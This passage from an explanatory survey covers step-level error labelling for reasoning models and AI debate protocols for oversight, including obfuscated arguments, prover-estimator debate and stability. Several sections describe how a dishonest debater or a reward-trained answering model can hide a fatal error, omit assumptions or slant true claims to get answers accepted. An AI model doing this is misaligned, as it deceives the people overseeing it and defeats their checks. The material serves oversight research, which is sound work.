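Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. Suppose the rectangle solution continued after step 4 with "Wait, the perimeter was 6w, so w = 6", and then found a length of 12 cm and an area of 72 square cm. The first error is still in step 3, but the final answer is correct. Under PRM800K's rule, the correction would get no label. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so they would reject both the correction and the right answer.

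Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, address this with two further ideas, error propagation and error cessation. Step 4 propagates the error by using the wrong width, and the correction ends it, so the steps that follow can count as correct. The researchers had a language model label 1.7 million examples this way to train a small reward model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead uses a labelling prompt that marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

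These labels record what happened in the reasoning, but someone relying on the answer needs to know whether any uncorrected error affects it. The final answer, 72, depends on steps 1 and 2 and the correction, but not on steps 3 and 4. To see this, a checker has to know which steps depend on which.

### Stating the premises of each step

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add that information before the check begins. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, with none to spare. If $\mathcal{F}(s \mid \mathcal{P})$ is 1 when step $s$ can be verified from the set $\mathcal{P}$ and 0 when it can't, the premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of step $s_i$ satisfy

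$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1, \qquad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i.$$

In the original rectangle solution, step 3's premise is step 2, step 4's premises are steps 1 and 3, and step 5's premises are steps 3 and 4. A language model first identifies these links. It then checks each step for calculation errors by looking at that step alone, and for logical errors by looking at only the step and its premises. A program then traces the links and marks any otherwise sound step that relies on a faulty one as an "accumulation error". Step 3 would be marked as an error in its own right, and steps 4 and 5 as accumulation errors.

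This improved accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points over a model given all the earlier steps at once. Some of the gain could come from better labelling of errors the model had already found, rather than from hiding irrelevant steps. The comparison model had to choose among four labels at once, including the accumulation label, whereas the new method used narrower questions and a program to label accumulation errors.

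The method also depends on finding the right premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them on grade-school problems and 90% on competition problems, but the small model Qwen 2.5 7B found only about 60%. If a checker finds 90% of premises and its misses are independent, it will lack at least one premise for about a fifth of the steps that need two. It may then reject a sound step because a premise is missing.

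Barkallah and colleagues apply the idea to full proofs. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each module, assuming that the results the module uses are true and checking that it meets the conditions for using them. In one example, an early lemma shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. Both statements could look reasonable in a long proof, but the mismatch is plain when the checker sees them side by side.

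On the competition proofs from Hard2Verify, this method caught about as many errors as a model reading the original proof, but with fewer false alarms. Its advantage was clearer on 100 research papers whose authors later disclosed errors, where it also found significantly more of the errors. Dividing a proof should help most with long papers, because the amount of text needed to check one module did not grow with the proof's length. The rewriting could introduce or hide an error, so the system can compare its version with the original and repair any differences.

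### Gaps between true steps

A proof can fail even though every step in it is true. Take this short argument that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

1. If n is even, then n² and n are both even.
2. The sum of two even numbers is even.
3. Therefore n² + n is even for every whole number n.

All three statements are true, including the conclusion, but the proof never considers odd numbers. Step 3 is the natural one to label negative, because it goes beyond what the earlier steps establish. The labeller therefore has to judge whether a step follows from the earlier ones, as well as whether it is true. The same approach would catch the missing sum in Kim and Lee's library problem, provided the labeller treats the final answer as a step.

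Labelling rules differ on whether to do this. Uesato and colleagues count a step as a major mistake if it is incorrect or the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Step 3 meets neither condition, so it would pass. ProcessBench counts missing justifications as errors if they affect the validity of the solution, and Pandit and colleagues give a step no credit unless the results it uses have enough support. The grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) are stricter still and list missing cases as grounds for rejecting a proof.

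*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has a less strict rule. A checker should flag a gap only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader couldn't fill the gap by standard methods. The proof above depends on step 3, but almost any mathematician could supply the odd case, since the sum of two odd numbers is even. The proof would pass under this rule but fail under the stricter one.

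The forgiving rule makes sense for experts, who often leave out routine steps. It is hard for a weak checker to apply, because a person who can't fill a gap doesn't know whether an expert could. Such a checker may reject a sound proof for skipping something routine, or assume that a serious gap is routine. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a fairly strong open model made the second mistake when it accepted a proof by cases that left out a whole case. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) takes the opposite approach and passes a step only after working out the missing details. Among 21 research-level proofs, it failed to verify three that were valid.

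It may be better to record gaps separately from false steps. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) distinguishes a "critical error", which breaks the argument, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has experts label the first fatal error and any recoverable errors separately, and calls a proof fully correct only if it has neither. In the parity proof, the labeller would mark step 3 as a gap and note that the odd case is missing. A strict examiner could then use that label to reject the proof, and a busy mathematician could use it to accept the proof.

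Someone still has to notice the gap. *ProofGap* (2026) describes a way to make this easier by writing out the assumptions available at each point of a solution and the goal the next step must establish. For step 3, the assumptions cover only even numbers but the goal covers all whole numbers, so a checker can see the mismatch without first thinking of the odd case.

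## Decomposition by the answering model compared with decomposition by the checker

In fact-checking, the checker usually divides the answer, but in maths the answering model usually does. A model rewarded in training for getting answers accepted could divide its argument in a way that makes an error harder to find.

The clearest case against letting the answering model break down its own answer comes from research on AI debate, a form of oversight that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. They break their arguments into smaller claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time until they reach one that the judge can settle. If this works, the judge can check one small part of an argument and reach a verdict on the whole, even when the whole is too large to read.

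### Errors that neither side can find

Researchers at OpenAI began testing debate in 2019 with people playing every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluator isn't an expert. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics problem, and another argued for a wrong answer. The judges were deliberately chosen to be weak checkers. To qualify, they had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and miss at least one easy physics problem.

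In each round, the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The problem has five premises:

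1. The conclusion is false, and both debaters know it.
2. The argument for it has many steps, and one wrong step is enough to make it fail.
3. Only one step, or very few, is wrong.
4. Neither debater knows which, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to them.

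The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether or not the argument is honest. In both cases, nearly every step holds up when checked, one debater trusts the whole argument, and the other insists it contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. To argue for a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but which one depends on A. The debater can split each claim in two similarly, using a new unsettled statement each time. After seven rounds in all, there are 128 claims, exactly one of them false, and each has a 99.2% chance of being true. The honest debater knows that one must be false but can't say which. A judge who checks ten at random has an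 8% chance of finding the false one.

Rating the steps more accurately doesn't solve this. Suppose a judge correctly rates each of 100 steps as 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

But the same ratings also fit an argument with exactly one false step in an unknown place, where the chance that every step is right is zero. They also fit an argument whose steps are all right or all wrong together because they depend on one doubtful assumption, and there the chance is 99%. No single step looks suspicious in any of the three arguments, so the all-must-pass rule would accept them all.

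As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments had a similar structure. In some of them, the debaters had written about 30 claims before laying out half the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. The evidence consists of examples, without win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the answer was "Not systematically".

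If an AI wrote out its whole argument, a checker could go through every step. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own computation is short.

### Estimating errors instead of finding them

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe, lists a protocol without obfuscated arguments among its requirements. The main candidate is prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. It works as follows:

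1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a human judges the one claim that remains.

If the human's verdict is $o$ (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimate was $\hat p$, the prover's reward in the last round is

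$$a\,(o - \hat p),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it called it about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the prover can also earn rewards by predicting where the estimates for the subclaims conflict with the estimate for the claim they came from, so the estimator can't change its position for free.

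An argument might have 100 subclaims, one of them false, with neither the prover nor the estimator knowing which. The estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the prover picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. Saying that 99% is too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from an error that neither side can find.

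This result depends on the estimator knowing about as much as the prover. A prover that secretly knew which subclaim was false could call the estimator's 99% for it too high and earn 0.99. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that the two sides must be similar models and that the estimator needs access to the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is much stronger, the guarantee fails. The estimator therefore has to be a strong model working on the weak checker's behalf, and the human judges only the last claim.

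The computation in the proof also limits how finely the prover can divide a claim in one round. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, so 100 subclaims would be infeasible. The prover would have to divide the argument into a few parts at a time over several rounds.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and the prover has that information. The estimator can still deny the conclusion by assuming that exactly one subclaim is false and rating each as 99% likely to be true. The prover correctly marks 99% as too low, but scores only 0.01. The dishonest prover averages zero, so training would have to detect a very small difference.

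To avoid this, the protocol needs arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have only a small effect on the whole. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any one part's truth value changes. An argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

whatever the connection between the errors. Lower values of $\rho$ are better. For an all-must-pass argument with 100 parts, $\rho$ is 100, because one error anywhere is enough to change the conclusion.

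Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. For the claim to be false, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so $\rho$ is 4. For an estimator to reject this claim, it would have to give the supporting studies an average 75% probability of being right. An honest prover could then earn 0.25 by pointing to one of them.

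If the prover can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it's sound. The protocol therefore accepts more false alarms to avoid missing errors. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them, and use debate for claims supported by many pieces of evidence.

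### Objections and a first test

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote in the same discussion that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. She and Christiano had described the difficulty of distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol doesn't distinguish them because it rejects both. She also acknowledged that honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

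However, independence is hard to confirm. Ten news reports supporting a claim provide little evidence if they all copied one press release. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but they leave open whether a human judge can tell when evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author says no specialist had checked it, tries to formalise this problem.

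Another objection, raised by a commenter, is that people might systematically rate negative-sounding claims as less probable. A prover that writes the subclaims and also picks which one the human will judge could exploit that bias, and an estimator that gave honest probabilities would lose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether the estimator could block claims that exploit such errors.

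The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The mistake came from how the preprint defined stability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 in place of the human judge. The models didn't learn either role reliably. With the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models didn't do clearly better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they came from.

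Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but they list small models and limited computing power among their limitations. They also trained the prover very little, updating it only once every five iterations, or at most 20 times in 100 iterations. They kept the debates short and planted no hidden errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. It does show that a model must be able to divide a claim sensibly before any reward for honest division can work.

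### The same answer divided by each side

Suppose a town asks a chatbot whether it should replace its diesel buses, and it replies:

> Yes, electric buses would save the town money. Each one costs $200,000 more than a diesel bus but saves $25,000 a year in fuel and maintenance, so it pays for itself in eight years. Buses last about twelve years.

In this made-up case, the chatbot got $25,000 by multiplying a saving of 50 cents a mile by 50,000 miles a year, a typical distance for a city bus. The town's buses run only 30,000 miles a year, so each would save $15,000 a year, and it would take more than 13 years to recover the extra cost. The table shows how the saving might appear on three lists of claims.

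| Who divides the answer | Claims about the saving | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model, openly | The town's buses each run 50,000 miles a year. An electric bus saves 50 cents a mile. | The first claim fails against the town's records. |
| Answering model, aiming for acceptance | A typical electric city bus saves $25,000 a year. | Passes |
| Checker | Each electric bus would save the town $25,000 a year. | Hard to confirm or reject |

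The mileage isn't in the text, so only the answering model can put it on the list. But a model that knows the mileage can also leave it out. The word "typical" makes the claim true, and the error is now in the unstated assumption that this town's buses are typical.

The checker has no incentive to hide the mileage, but it has no information showing that the calculation used mileage. It could also drop "the town" when extracting the claim, a common fault in extracted lists, and the claim would then pass as well.

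The answering model's advantage has limits too. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from how it reached its answer. Experts often rely on intuition built from many examples, and they can't always turn it into steps that a layperson could verify. A model in that position could produce a tidy list of steps that had little to do with why it was confident.

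Requiring every claim on the list to be true still leaves the answering model free to choose among true claims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They show that a debater can slant its reports too slightly to affect the verdict, yet over many rounds these slants can reveal a lot about a question the judge wasn't asked to consider. The analysis measures the information in the debate, but the effect on human readers could be larger or smaller. Their partial remedy is to have the opponent look for a persistent bias across several rounds. Someone reviewing a list of claims could similarly check whether the wording and omissions all favour the same conclusion, since checking each claim separately would not reveal this.

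Having the checker divide the text doesn't prevent obfuscation either. If an argument depends on 128 claims and one is false, a faithful list will contain the same 128 claims. The checker may do better to ignore the argument and divide the question in its own way. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who claims that a huge number has no prime factors below a certain value and none above it. Checking those claims could mean factoring the number, which is impractical. But a quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A checker who knows the test can skip the debater's argument, although many weak checkers wouldn't know it.

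### Letting the checker object to the division

Debaters can also share control over the division. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the first debater, Alice, divides her claim and says which subclaims are true. Her opponent, Bob, then either picks a subclaim to dispute or wins by showing that her division is too sensitive to small errors.

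The main example is a claim that holds if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do, but the claim is false, so at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 papers must then be wrong or not support the claim. Without knowing where the errors are, Bob has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of the 66 at random, and a 95% chance with eleven picks. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object to the division instead.

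The reduction in human checking is larger when the papers' claims also need to be divided. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing well at each level, he catches a lie in at least one debate out of 64 on average, so 191 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A human judges one claim at the end of each debate, or 191 claims in total.

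This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover–estimator debate holds on average over many questions. But it doesn't help with arguments that depend on every step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask for verdicts but can't use anything about how people reach them. An honest debater whose only argument is a 100-step proof that depends on every step would still lose or need about as much checking as before.

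The checker can also demand that the answer be broken down further. In the bus example, asking where the $25,000 came from would force the chatbot to state the mileage or make up another explanation. Barnes and Christiano's rules for AI debates make such questions harder to evade by letting the opponent put them to a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. That copy has no information about which part of the argument was later challenged, so the debater has less chance to change its meaning to suit the dispute. A user could try something similar by asking several fresh copies of the chatbot what mileage the calculation assumes and treating different answers as a warning.

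Another of their rules addresses true claims that give a false impression by adding a question to every round about which answer the listed claims support. A debater who can't fault any single claim can use this question to dispute the conclusion, for example by arguing that savings for typical buses don't apply to this town. The list therefore includes the step from the claims to the conclusion, whoever divided the answer.

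Demands for more detail give the checker more to check, and a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question to prevent the debate from ending. Barnes and Christiano therefore make debaters give up a little of their score to choose where the argument goes next.

A third party could divide the answer instead, as in the study where a model split faulty programs into functions to help people repair them. That model gained nothing from having the programs accepted. Kim and Lee's translator, which was rewarded for convincing a verifier, left a crucial sum out of one proof. So separating the roles isn't enough if the third party's reward still depends on acceptance. A third party that sees only the finished answer also has no more information about the town's mileage than the checker does. It would need access to the answering model's working, and even then it might miss the same things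 as the answering model if both come from the same base model.

### Changing only who divides

To isolate the effect of who divides, an experiment should give checkers the same answers with different lists of claims. The lists could come from four sources:

- the answering model, asked simply to list what its answer depends on
- the same model after training that rewards it when checkers accept its lists
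- a model working for the checker, which sees only the answer
- a third model that also sees the answering model's working and earns nothing from acceptance

All four lists should have about the same length and number of claims. Checkers should have the same time for each list and shouldn't know who wrote it. Some answers should be sound, and the others should each contain one known error, either in a claim, in a link between claims, or in an unstated assumption like the mileage. The study should report missed errors separately for each location, along with false alarms.

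Testing the four kinds of list with three error locations would require 3,480 judgements of faulty answers and 1,160 of sound ones, assuming about 290 judgements per group, as in a direct test of layouts. At two minutes per judgement, the checking would take about 155 hours.

If checkers missed more errors with lists from the model trained with rewards than with lists from the same model before that training, the likely cause would be its incentives, and having a neutral third party write the list might help. If they missed the most errors with their own lists, the cause would be that they lack skill or information, and it would make more sense to let the answering model write the list and let the checker object to it. If they missed unstated assumptions no matter who wrote the list, letting them question the model would help more than improving the list.
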